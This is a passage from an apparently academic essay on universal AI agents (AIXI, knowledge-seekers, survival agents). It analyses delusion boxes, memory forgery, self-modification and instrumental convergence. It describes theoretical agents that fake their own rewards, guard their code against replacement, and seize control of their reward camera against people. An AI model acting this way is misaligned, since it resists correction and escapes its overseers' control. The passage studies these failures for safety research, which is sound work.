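The goal-seeker has to produce a whole series of observations that passes its test. Suppose the shortest such series has length s and the real route to the goal takes l steps. Because each step of delay halves the value of success, using the box is worth at least P(DB) · 2^−s, and taking the real route is worth at most 2^−l. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

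P(DB) > 2^(s − l)

The delivery robot needs three images. The threshold is 2^−7, or about 0.8 percent, if the office is 10 steps away, and below one in 100,000 if it is 20 steps away.

These thresholds are so low mainly because of the horizon function. If each step of delay reduced the value of success by only 1 percent, the same calculation for the ten-step route would give a threshold of about 93 percent. A patient goal-seeker would need much stronger evidence before this argument applied to it. But the calculation treats a failed attempt as worthless, although the robot could still deliver the parcel afterward. If the patient robot could notice the failure after three steps and then take the real route, it would need a probability of only about 29 percent.

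The prediction-seeker can program the box to output the same observation forever. To see how much this helps, suppose there are only two possible observations, 0 and 1. Each time the agent predicts wrongly, it discards every environment that predicted the same wrong observation, and these held at least half of the surviving weight. If the true environment has a prior weight of 2^−100, the agent can make at most 100 errors, because one more would bring the total surviving weight below 2^−100, and the true environment is never discarded.

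Suppose that the environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/8. If the agent programs the box to output only zeros, these environments all make the same correct prediction at every step, and the agent never discards any of them. It can therefore make at most three errors in total. Ring and Orseau conclude that the prediction-seeker will use the box as soon as it believes that one more likely than not exists.

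However, the prediction-seeker has less incentive to use the box than the reward-seeker does. A reward-seeker that normally gets 0.5 per step gains another 0.5 each step it uses the box. In a deterministic world, the prediction-seeker in this example can avoid at most 100 errors, however long it lives, because the box offers no advantage once the agent predicts its surroundings perfectly. In a noisy world, it would keep making errors without the box, so the advantage would last.

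The three agents also differ in how much of the world they can still see when they use the box. The reward-seeker's observation has two parts, and it needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still see the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, except that it loses none of its ability to reason or to receive information. The other two agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world. For the goal-seeker, this is only temporary. It can reach its goal only once, so after three false images it has no reason either to keep using the box or to stop.

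### Why the knowledge-seeker looks at the world

The fourth result is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the delusion box. The argument reverses the one about the prediction-seeker. If the agent sets the box to output only zeros, it can never rule out any of the environments with a box, because they all predict those zeros. In the example, the surviving weight cannot fall below 1/8. If the agent observes the inner environment instead, the weight can fall much further, perhaps to the 2^−100 of the true environment. On the Shannon scale, the agent learns at most 3 bits from the zeros and up to 100 from the inner environment.

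The result does not depend on these numbers. Suppose the agent knows how the box works and is considering a plan that uses it. It could follow the same plan without the box by calculating what the box would have done to each raw observation and choosing its next ordinary action accordingly. The inner environment would behave the same way, because it has no access to the box's program. Any environment that correctly predicts the raw observations also correctly predicts the processed ones, so using the box can only hide differences between environments, and the agent would learn at least as much without it.

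A reward-seeker cannot replace the box with a calculation in this way. It could work out that the box would have shown it a reward of 1, but it would not receive that reward.

The word "consistently" in the result matters because the knowledge-seeker may have reason to use the box occasionally, most obviously to learn what it does. Some programs are also harmless. If the box swaps red and green in every image, the agent can swap them back, so it loses no information and is indifferent to whether it uses the program. The argument rules out only the permanent use of programs that destroy information.

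### Whether knowledge can be faked

Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agents differ because an agent can easily fake a reward but cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment, since it already knows whatever it would introduce. He was "not 100% sure", but thought knowledge-seeking might be the only nontrivial utility function with this property.

Noise is the most serious problem for the explanation. Hibbard notes that the argument about the knowledge-seeker works only if the box cannot produce random observations. Ring and Orseau's box meets this condition because the function d always gives the same output for the same input. But if the box could also generate random numbers, the agent could write a program without knowing what it would output, and could no longer replace the box with a calculation.

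If the inner environment offered four equally likely observations at each step and the box offered eight, the square and Shannon agents would choose the box and stay there, for the same reason they watch a detuned television. The KL-KSA would ignore the box, provided that its hypotheses described the box's observations as random. An agent therefore cannot fake information gain, although once it has a source of noise it can fake a high value of −ρ(h), the utility function that Ring and Orseau used.

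Designers of practical learning systems have the same problem. They get many of these systems to explore by rewarding novel observations or prediction errors. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes between a noisy television that is already on and one that the agent turns on itself with a remote control. The remote control is like a delusion box that can only produce noise. As the noise gets stronger, it increasingly dominates these rewards.

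Hibbard also mentions the condition that the agent cannot already predict its environment. If it can, it has nothing left to learn outside the box, so it loses nothing by overwriting its observations.

Orseau's explanation also relies on the agent's unlimited computing power. A real machine often cannot predict its own program's output. It could program the box to display the digits of a number that is very hard to compute, and each digit would surprise it. It would arguably be learning mathematics rather than faking knowledge, but it would learn nothing about the inner environment.

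His suggestion that only knowledge has this property is probably too strong. An agent could get a utility of 1 whenever it sends a certain action to the inner environment. The box cannot fake that action, because it alters only observations. Orseau might call this utility function trivial, since the agent needs to know nothing about the world to maximize it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives two less trivial examples, in which utility depends on the agent's learned model of the environment. These agents avoid deluding themselves because false observations would make it harder to get what they value. Hibbard acknowledges he has not proved this for any broad class of agents, but one sound example is enough to show that knowledge is not the only goal with this property.

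Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for building an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard is less enthusiastic because the agent's utility and horizon functions are so specialized. An agent that only wants to learn is little help to someone who wants a parcel delivered. Hibbard adds in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that knowledge-seekers can still take harmful actions in pursuit of their goal, so resisting the delusion box does not make them safe.

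### How much the arguments establish

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. He also points out that they hold for any prior, so they don't depend on the peculiarities of AIXI or the Solomonoff prior.

The results about the first three agents assume that the agent has found the box. Hibbard says that a reward-seeker can bring P(DB) as close to 1 as necessary by exploring. But AIXI sometimes stops exploring too soon, and an agent that has settled for a fairly good reward might never try the actions that would reveal the box. It is safer to say that a reward-seeker will use a delusion box if it becomes confident enough that one exists. More careful reasoning would not stop it. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is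 a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, and Ring and Orseau note that even this design would not prevent an agent from using the box.

The knowledge-seeker's result has a different weakness, because it concerns an agent that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau define this informed version of each agent by replacing ρ with the true environment in line (2) of the template, where the agent predicts the results of its actions. The informed knowledge-seeker's utility is still −ρ(h), so ρ determines what counts as a discovery. The agent is like a teacher who knows the answer and chooses the experiments that would teach a student the most.

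Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave like the informed one and avoid constant use of the box, but they do not prove this. Orseau's theorem about asymptotic optimality, from the same year, supports their claim for deterministic environments and certain horizon functions. The learner may still test the box occasionally, for example to check whether it works as before.

The horizon function causes a smaller problem. It gives weight only to the time step m steps ahead, which moves forward as time passes. Suppose the agent considers just a few possible environments and has only one thing left to learn, the contents of a drawer it can open at any time. Opening the drawer now is no better than opening it at the next step, because either way the agent will know the contents by the step that counts. At the next step, the same is true again. If the agent breaks ties in favor of the box,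 it could keep using the box and never open the drawer. This cannot happen if every wasted step leaves the agent knowing less than it could have, as it probably would in a rich environment.

### When the environment rewrites the agent's memory

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring instead let the environment rewrite the agent's memory of its history. The agent assumes this memory is accurate when it chooses its actions. It can still detect some forgeries, because it can calculate what it would have done at each point in the past. If the memory contains an action it would not have taken, the memory is false. To avoid detection, the environment therefore has to predict the agent's choices.

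Orseau and Ring argue that a forger can do this with a prediction-seeker. In a world where the observation is always 0, or one where it is always 1, the agent eventually predicts perfectly and settles into behavior that a program can reproduce. An environment can then give the agent a complete false past from either world and switch between the two at every step. The agent never finds an action in its memory that it would not have taken. The same method works on a reward-seeker, because in some environments it stops exploring and also becomes predictable.

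The knowledge-seeker is harder to deceive. If a program could always predict the agent's actions, two environments could differ only in what happened after actions the agent never took. The agent would never discover which one it was in, which would contradict the proof that it learns to act optimally. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can forge the agent's memory only a finite number of times without making a detectable mistake.

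This conclusion assumes that a forger has to predict the agent's actions, but Orseau and Ring admit that they have not ruled out forgeries that systematically transform the existing memory. It also assumes that the agent has a reliable clock, so that it can check whether its memory contains the right number of steps. Without a clock, the environment can repeatedly delete the last part of the agent's memory, change one observation and let the agent continue from there. Orseau and Ring prove that this works on agents with any policy, so even a knowledge-seeker can keep losing parts of its past without noticing.

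## Where different objectives produce the same behavior

The delusion box separates the knowledge-seeker from the other three agents. But Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite an agent's code, and concluded that the reward-seeker, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker all become "mere survival agents" there. If they are right, three apparently different objectives lead to the same behavior, and the four utility functions may represent fewer than four final goals.

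### The survival agent

In this version of the model, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. At each step, an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. The agent can also rewrite itself, so each action contains an ordinary action, a program for the box and the next version of the agent's code. Every percept includes the current code, and the box cannot falsify that part of the percept.

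Planning has to change as well. In the original template, the agent assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. An agent with modifiable code instead works out which code would be running after each possible history and what that code would do, then rates the results by its present utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt and three coauthors conclude that the power to modify oneself is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the effects of any modification and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that judged results by whatever utility function it would have later could give itself one that always returns 1.

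The survival agent cares only about its code. If c₀ is its original code and c is its code at the latest step, then

u(h) = 1 if c = c₀, and 0 otherwise

Like the reward-seeker, it counts the next m steps equally. It preserves the exact text of its code, so it would resist an improvement as firmly as damage, even if the improved program were better at avoiding danger. But it would let the environment delete its code for one step if that secured two more steps with its code intact later.

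Learning about threats helps the survival agent avoid them, so it explores when it expects exploring to be safe. Ring and Orseau state that it stops exploring in some environments (Statement 5). Suppose action 1 is safe, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never chooses action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or even the only protection against a new threat, the agent will not find out. AIXI can stop exploring in the same way if action 0 leads to a low reward instead of deletion.

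### A reward-seeker that guards its code

Statement 6 is that an optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box is equivalent to an optimal survival agent. The argument requires four conditions:

- The agent knows the true environment, including the box.
- Only one program can replace the agent's code. This "simpleton" always sends the same action to the inner environment and makes the box output 0.
- The box can report a false reward without hiding anything, because the rest of the observation still contains the true reward and all other information from the inner environment.
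- The two agents have the same horizon function.

An optimal reward-seeker with intact code always makes the box report a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the box reports 0. The reward is therefore 1 when the code is intact and 0 when it is not, which is the survival agent's utility function. (Strictly, each reward depends on the code one step earlier, but this only shifts the horizon by a step.)

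For example, suppose that an agent expects its code to stay intact for 80 of the next 100 steps in a busy workshop and for 95 in a locked cellar. The true reward is 0.9 per intact step in the workshop and 0.5 in the cellar, and the simpleton earns nothing in either place. Without a box, a reward-seeker chooses the workshop, which is worth 72 to it, over the cellar, which is worth 47.5. A survival agent chooses the cellar because its code stays intact for more steps there. With a box, every intact step is worth 1 to both agents, so both choose the cellar.

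Even so, the two utility functions agree only on the histories that an optimal reward-seeker would produce. If an intact agent left the box alone and received a true reward of 0.5, that step would be worth 0.5 to the reward-seeker and 1 to the survival agent. Because the box is available, this difference never affects a decision.

The condition on the simpleton matters even more. If the simpleton made the box output a reward of 1, the reward-seeker would get the maximum whether or not its own code survived, so it would have no reason to protect that code. The survival agent would still protect its own. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced a similar choice, the Simpleton Gambit. An agent can get more reward than it could any other way, but only by making itself unable to do anything except some default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton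 Gambit*, a utility-maximizing agent would accept because this maximizes its utility. That is true if the agent's utility is reward, but a survival agent would refuse, since no reward can make up for permanently losing its code.

Ring and Orseau nevertheless think the result has a more general meaning, and that real-world reward-seekers could behave precisely like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. This is plausible where any replacement for the agent's code would probably collect less reward, as most randomly altered versions of a program would.

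### Goal-seekers, prediction-seekers and knowledge-seekers

The result for the goal-seeker is much less definite because it depends on the goal. To use the box, the agent has to cover up observations that might warn it of threats. Ring and Orseau expect it either to find a safe place before using the box, or to pursue its goal in the inner environment unless that is too dangerous. It might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. But it needs to be safe only until it reaches the goal, so calling it a mere survival agent is an exaggeration. The delivery robot, for example, needs three false images, and after the third it has no reason to protect its code.

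For the prediction-seeker, Ring and Orseau assume that the replacement program makes the box pass on the true observations. In a complex environment these would be hard to predict, so the agent does best if it keeps its code and uses the box to feed itself predictable observations. The optimal prediction-seeker therefore behaves much like a survival agent. A learning prediction-seeker has to look at the world to find out what threatens its code, but looking leads to prediction errors, so it may blind itself with the box at times when a survival agent would keep watch.

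The knowledge-seeker also tries to keep its code, because it needs that code to keep choosing its actions intelligently. Ring and Orseau nevertheless claim, in Statement 7, that it cannot be reduced to a survival agent. They argue for this with a simpler, related agent, a surprise-seeker that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent receives only predictable observations, so every surprise shows that the code is intact, but intact code does not guarantee a surprise. In a sealed room where nothing ever happens, a survival agent with intact code gets full utility, while the surprise-seeker gets none.

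Once agents that seek reward or correct predictions have the delusion box, they need only more time, which they get by staying intact. A knowledge-seeking agent still has to decide where to go and what to examine. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of modification to make it more timid, but it would still leave the cellar for the workshop if the cellar contained nothing new.

### Different ends, shared means

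Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis offers a general explanation for such resemblances. It holds that some subgoals increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is self-preservation, and another is "goal-content integrity", because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. A universal agent's code includes its utility function, so by guarding its code the agent protects both itself and its goal.

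Bostrom dislikes the term "drives" for these shared aims because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so. People with different goals file because trouble with the tax authorities would interfere with most of those goals.

The thesis allows exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because they would not trust it otherwise. It might also delete a part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and almost never affects a decision. A reward-seeker would accept such changes if they led to enough extra reward, but a survival agent would not. Statement 6 excludes these cases because it allows only the simpleton as a replacement.

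Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that Bostrom is too quick to infer that agents will pursue what would help them. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. This objection is weaker for universal agents, because u already includes everything such an agent values. Instrumental convergence is therefore easier to establish for universal agents than for people, or for machines with several competing goals.

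Exploration is another means to different goals. In the maze experiments by Aslanides and colleagues, the approximation of AIXI explored much more under the independent-tiles model than in the known maze, where it stayed at the dispenser once it got there. With independent tiles, there might be a better dispenser elsewhere, so the agent sometimes had reason to move on. Under both models, it had mostly stopped exploring by about step 150.

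A reward-seeker might even perform a scientific experiment. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent cannot tell from its observations whether its reward is information about something else or is itself the goal. Their popular article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, describes a device that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The agent reads the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. So far, its rewards have matched both the number on the display and the number captured by the camera. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

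A knowledge-seeker might run the same test, because it distinguishes two hypotheses. But the reward-seeker runs it only if it does not risk much reward, and then uses the answer to try to make sure that the camera sees a 1 forever. It spends all the energy it can get on protecting the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent has no strong built-in conviction that the display is what matters. Even if every assumption holds, the agent guards the camera to get reward, and would presumably let a program that could guard the camera better replace its own code.

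### Whether power is a goal in itself

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that universal agents seek power for its own sake as well as for reward. They measure power as empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's next k actions and the resulting history. Mutual information is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If an agent can reliably reach any of eight distinguishable places, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it is in a locked cell where every action has the same result, its empowerment is 0.

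They study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Let π\* be the optimal policy and ζ the agent's prediction of its own behavior. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the divergence between the two, and derive

variational empowerment = empowerment − expected Σ KL(π\*‖ζ)

The sum runs over the next k steps. Variational empowerment is an estimate of true empowerment. As Self-AIXI learns, the divergence shrinks to 0 and the estimate reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that universal agents maximize empowerment. They think their concerns about power-seeking apply even to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

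The equation does not seem to support this conclusion. Learning closes the gap between the estimate and the agent's true empowerment in its current situation, but gives the agent no reason to move to a situation where its true empowerment is higher. If AIXI gets a reward of 1 per step in the cell and 0.5 in the hall, it goes into the cell. According to Hayashi and Takahashi, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, so it must learn to go into the cell too.

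Empowerment is also different from curiosity. A KL-KSA that has already learned everything about the hall gains nothing from being able to move around in it, so it would be indifferent between the hall and a cell it knew equally well. An agent that valued empowerment itself would still prefer the hall.

### Removing the use of the means

These examples use a general test to tell means from ends. The theorist changes the situation so that the supposed means no longer helps, and checks whether the agent still pursues it.

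In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) consider environments that can end, and interpret the probability missing from the agent's predictions as its probability of death. Death is then worth the same to the agent as an endless state with a reward of 0. They prove that a universal reward-maximizer that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and it can still earn a positive reward, but seeks death if all rewards are negative.

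Subtracting 1 from every reward, which normally changes no decisions, can thus reverse the agent's attitude to survival. A life with a reward of 0.8 per step is still better than one with 0.5 when the rewards become −0.2 and −0.5, but both are now worse than death. A survival agent ignores rewards, so the subtraction would not affect it.

For a similar test of the knowledge-seeker, suppose a grid has 16 tiles, one of which is a dispenser that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is on it. The agent knows everything about the world except which tile is the dispenser, and it considers each tile equally likely, so it starts with log₂ 16, or 4 bits, of uncertainty. The KL-KSA's total information gain over its life is 4 bits minus whatever uncertainty remains, so it can never exceed 4 bits. The first empty tile yields log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits, and finding the dispenser yields all the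 remaining bits.

A reward-seeker and a KL-KSA may search the grid in the same way until one of them finds the dispenser. After that, every action is worth 0 to the KL-KSA, while the reward-seeker stays on the dispenser and collects another 100 in reward over the next 100 steps. If the first 15 tiles are empty, their behavior differs even sooner, because the KL-KSA knows what is on the last tile without visiting it, but the reward-seeker still has to go there.

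Now suppose there is no delusion box, but the environment may overwrite the agent's code with a program that either leaves the grid forever or stands still.

| Agent | Program that leaves; dispenser not yet found | Program that leaves; agent on the dispenser | Program that stands still; agent on the dispenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Guards its code | Guards its code | Indifferent |
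| KL-KSA | Guards its code | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Survival | Guards its code | Guards its code | Guards its code |

Only the survival agent values survival for its own sake, as the second and third situations show. Someone who saw only the first might think that all three agents did.

A KL-KSA with the Solomonoff prior may never run out of hypotheses, so it might guard its code forever, as a survival agent would, and an observer could not count on seeing it stop. Its reason for guarding the code would still be instrumental, because it would stop if there were nothing left to learn.

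Shared behavior is therefore poor evidence of a shared final goal when the same means would serve several different goals. This is why Bostrom's two theses are compatible, since the convergence thesis is about agents whose final goals differ. Statement 6 fails to reduce reward-seeking to survival, but this does not prove that the reward-seeker, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have different final goals, since they may still differ only in how they score their percepts.

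## Whether different behavior shows different final goals

Agents that behave differently may seem likely to have different goals, even if shared behavior is a poor guide to shared goals. When one person spends a free afternoon in the library and another in the pub, we normally assume they want different things. The inference looks even safer for universal agents, because if two of them share a prior, horizon and history, only a difference in their utility functions can explain why one turns on the television and the other opens the drawer.

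The inference has two weak points. It treats a utility function as a goal, but any behavior fits some utility function, even behavior that nobody would call pursuing a goal. It also assumes that the agents have the same beliefs, which an observer cannot check from their actions alone. The person in the pub may prefer books but believe that the library is closed.

### A utility function for every policy

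Take any policy π, however pointless, and define

uπ(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise

In the template, an agent that follows π now gets the maximum utility of 1 at every step in every possible environment. If it departs from π even once, it gets 0 at every later step. So π is optimal under any prior and any horizon function.

Suppose π makes a robot raise its left arm at odd steps and its right arm at even steps. The robot could start with the Solomonoff prior, learn the layout of the building and work out how to deliver every parcel in it, but none of this would affect which arm it raises, because the prescribed movement is worth the same to it whatever it believes. AIXI's beliefs do affect its actions, because they determine how much reward it expects from each one.

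The construction also works for the agents that interest theorists. If π is AIXI's policy, an agent with utility function uπ acts exactly as AIXI does in every situation, but its utility is the same whether it receives a reward of 0 or 1. So even a complete record of an agent's behavior never determines a single utility function.

If the function instead scored each step separately, giving 1 whenever the latest action matched π, the agent could have a reason to deviate from π. Suppose π prescribes opening a hatch, and the world ends when the hatch opens. An agent with a horizon of 100 steps gets 1 for opening it and 99 for refusing once and obeying afterward, so it refuses. An agent that maximizes uπ opens the hatch, because refusing even once would reduce all its later utility to 0. An agent that follows a policy therefore differs from one that tries to follow it as often as possible, and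 only the second has a reason to plan.

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the construction to criticize a common argument that very capable AI systems will be goal-directed. The argument relies on "coherence" theorems, which show, roughly, that an agent will make choices that leave it worse off for certain unless it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's reply to two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others made the first point before Shah, and gives the example of a creature that just twitches.

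Both replies to Shah accept this logic but dispute how much it matters. According to the *Comment*, the argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts argues that coherence still pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior. That dispute is about which machines people are likely to build. Shah's point holds for universal agents either way, because the template accepts uπ as readily as reward. There are more utility functions than goals, so agents with different utility functions don't necessarily have different goals.

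### What a goal has to do

Shah proposes a way to tell them apart in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. They make the same moves, so a record of their games would not distinguish them. But suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that ascribing a goal should let us predict what an agent will do in new circumstances, by working out which behavior would best achieve that goal. "Winning" does this for the searching program and fails for the table. (The table's good play is still a sign that somebody wanted to win, namely whoever filled it in.)

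Shah's test is difficult to apply to universal agents because a policy already prescribes an action for every possible history. No situation is new to it, so uπ fits whatever the agent goes on to do. If the tic-tac-toe table had separate entries for each set of rules, it would pass Shah's test too. But uπ doesn't help an observer who has seen only part of the behavior. An observer who has recorded an agent's first 50 actions can use the hypothesis that it wants reward to predict the 51st, though the prediction may be wrong. The observer can't predict anything from the hypothesis that the agent wants to follow its policy without already knowing the policy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the related point that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above all others. An observer can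 specify that function only after seeing what the agent did.

A goal should also be simpler than the behavior it explains. Suppose there are two possible actions and two possible percepts. Over 20 steps, a policy has to specify an action for about a million sequences of percepts, so an arbitrary policy takes about a million bits to write down. Over 300 steps, there are more sequences than atoms in the observable universe. The function uπ has to encode the action for every sequence, whereas "the reward in the latest percept" takes a few words to state and, together with a prior and a horizon, determines all those actions.

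A better requirement than simplicity alone is that describing the agent as a planner with a certain goal should be shorter than any description that leaves the goal out. If simplicity were enough, the arm-raiser would count as having a goal, because its policy is short. So would Shah's example of an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter A, which he does not want to count. AIXI easily meets the better requirement. The arm-raiser does not, because "left, right, left, right" already describes it fully, and adding a planner only makes the description longer. Shah admits that he does not know how to draw the line in theory.

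In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses what he calls a somewhat informal definition, under which an agent has goals if it achieves "similar outcomes from very different starting positions". If an agent ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The definition excludes the arm-raiser in most cases, since its movements break a vase in one room and have no effect in another. It also has the advantage that an observer can apply it without knowing how the agent works.

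However, the result depends on how the observer describes the outcomes. A knowledge-seeker might end up in the cellar of one building and on the roof of another, and the only thing the two outcomes share is that it has few hypotheses left to eliminate. An observer who recorded only its position would conclude that it had no goal. The test can also give false positives. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and agents with many different goals may all adopt the same useful means, such as keeping their code intact.

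None of these criteria is exact, but they mostly give the same results for the agents in this family. Reward, correct predictions and the elimination of hypotheses are all short to state, and each lets us predict what the agent will do in situations it has never been in. For an arbitrary π, uπ is neither short to state nor useful for such predictions. So being able to invent a utility function for a twitch is no reason to doubt that AIXI and the knowledge-seekers have goals of some kind.

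### When beliefs take the place of goals

Different behavior is also weak evidence of different final goals because agents with the same goal can act differently if their beliefs differ. Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a suitable prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy while it still cares only about reward. They call this a dogmatic prior because fear of going to hell keeps the agent faithful to an arbitrary ideology.

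The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior ρ, a policy π and a small number ε. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ρ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure, ν starts to give a reward of 0 and never stops. In effect, every possible world acquires a twin that is identical except that it punishes disobedience. The new prior is the mixture

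ρ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ρ

Only the relative weights matter, so ν gets 1/(1 + ε) of the total and ρ gets the rest. If ε is 0.1, the agent is 91 percent sure that disobedience leads to hell. The new prior is still universal, because it gives some weight to every computable environment.

Evidence can't correct this strange belief while the agent obeys π. ν and ρ make the same predictions about an obedient agent, so nothing it observes can change their shares. It could learn the truth only by disobeying, which it expects to be a disaster. If value is measured as average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, disobeying is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.09, even if the agent is sure that unpunished disobedience would earn the maximum reward. If it expects more than 0.1 from π, it obeys.

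The theorem requires the policy π to be computable, since otherwise a universal prior would not cover the environment ν. It also requires that the agent has followed π so far and that, under ρ, it expects more than ε from continuing to do so. If the agent expects almost nothing from following π, it has little to lose and may risk deviating.

Within these limits, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform very badly. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the prior can tie AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. With a row of slot machines, such a prior can keep AIXI forever at any machine that pays something on average. Leike and Hutter also point out that AIXI does learn to predict bits if it looks only one step ahead, because threats about the distant future can't deter it. Once it knows the sequence well enough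 to see that the policy's next guess is wrong, it expects no reward for following the policy and loses nothing by guessing differently.

The result is even stronger if the agent has a finite lifetime. For any policy, some universal prior makes that policy's action the only optimal one at every step of the agent's life. This includes the policies of finite-lived knowledge-seekers, so a reward-maximizer with the right prior could act exactly like a knowledge-seeker throughout its life.

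The dogmatic prior and the function uπ both make departing from π worth little or nothing to the agent. Under the dogmatic prior the agent expects to be punished for departing, while under uπ it does not value what comes after. An observer can infer only the product of probability and utility from the agent's actions, not each factor separately. Similarly, the neighbors of a man who never leaves his house cannot tell whether he loves being at home or is terrified of the street.

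Dogmatic priors are hard to dismiss as a trick, because nobody has found a good definition of a natural universal Turing machine. (A universal Turing machine can run any program, and choosing one amounts to choosing the prior's programming language.) Leike and Hutter do call the machines behind dogmatic priors unnatural. But requiring that an ordinary machine be able to simulate the new one with a short program does not help much, because it leaves open which machine is ordinary. The extra length needed for a dogmatic machine is also only about the length of a description of π and ε, which is small for a policy such as "stay at the first slot machine". In the other direction, the dogmatic machine can run all the ordinary machine's programs using only 4 extra bits when ε is 0.1.

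This objection applies to anyone who has to infer goals from behavior alone, but not to the comparisons between AIXI and its variants, because the theorist gives every agent the same prior.

### Bennett's argument against orthogonality

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) draws a much larger conclusion from AIXI's dependence on its machine. Michael Timothy Bennett objects to treating an agent as software that can be assessed apart from the hardware that interprets it. He calls this treatment "computational dualism", by analogy with the separation of mind and body, and proposes describing cognition as part of the environment instead.

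Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, tries to use this to refute the orthogonality thesis. He counts the universal Turing machine as AIXI's body, since it interprets everything AIXI does. Changing the machine can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly, so its intelligence depends on its body, and he holds that the same is true of all agents. He adds that each body suits some goals better than others. He concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent, because the body connects them.

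The premise about AIXI is well founded. Leike and Hutter prove that for any machine used to measure intelligence on Legg and Hutter's scale, AIXI with some other machine scores close to the lowest possible value. They also prove that on some versions of the scale, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the highest. They conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

The dogmatic prior is an example of a body that suits one goal better than another. Suppose AIXI and a twin that maximizes 1 − r both have a prior that gives high weight to an environment ν, in which leaving a policy that earns 0.5 per step leads to hell, where r is always 0. AIXI follows the policy and never finds out whether the threat is real. The twin soon leaves the policy because hell is the best outcome for it. If the threat is empty, the twin discards ν as soon as it receives a percept that ν ruled out,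 and from then on it learns as well as an agent with an ordinary prior.

But the two agents in this example have the same machine and different utility functions. Nothing about the machine prevented the theorist from choosing either utility function, and with a better machine both agents would learn well. The main reply to Bennett is that a theorist can hold the prior fixed while varying the utility function. His argument shows that one body may serve some goals better than others, but it does not identify a goal that no highly intelligent agent could have.

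Whether that is enough depends on what the thesis claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, states it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. Armstrong defends a similar version, with much the same exceptions as Bostrom, and says he is not trying to show that intelligence and goals vary freely. Bennett's argument does not refute the claim that such agents can exist. In fact, if, as he says, the right body can make any policy optimal, a capable agent should be easier to find for any given goal.

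Bennett does have a fair objection to Bostrom's wording, which says that agents can "freely vary" along both axes. If this means that replacing an agent's goal and changing nothing else always leaves the agent equally competent, the example of AIXI and its twin refutes it. Bennett seems to have had something like this in mind at first, since the original abstract argued against the "strong" orthogonality thesis. He later dropped the word "strong", and the argument does not support the broader claim.

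The reply needs one qualification, because some priors are so bad that the utility function makes no difference to which actions the agent prefers. Leike and Hutter describe an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. It adds m random bits to the start of every program, which scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. As far as the agent can tell, every action then leads to the same percepts with the same probabilities. A reward-maximizer, a reward-minimizer and a knowledge-seeker would all be indifferent between all their actions, so nobody could discover by watching them that their utility functions differ.

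### The case of the noisy screen

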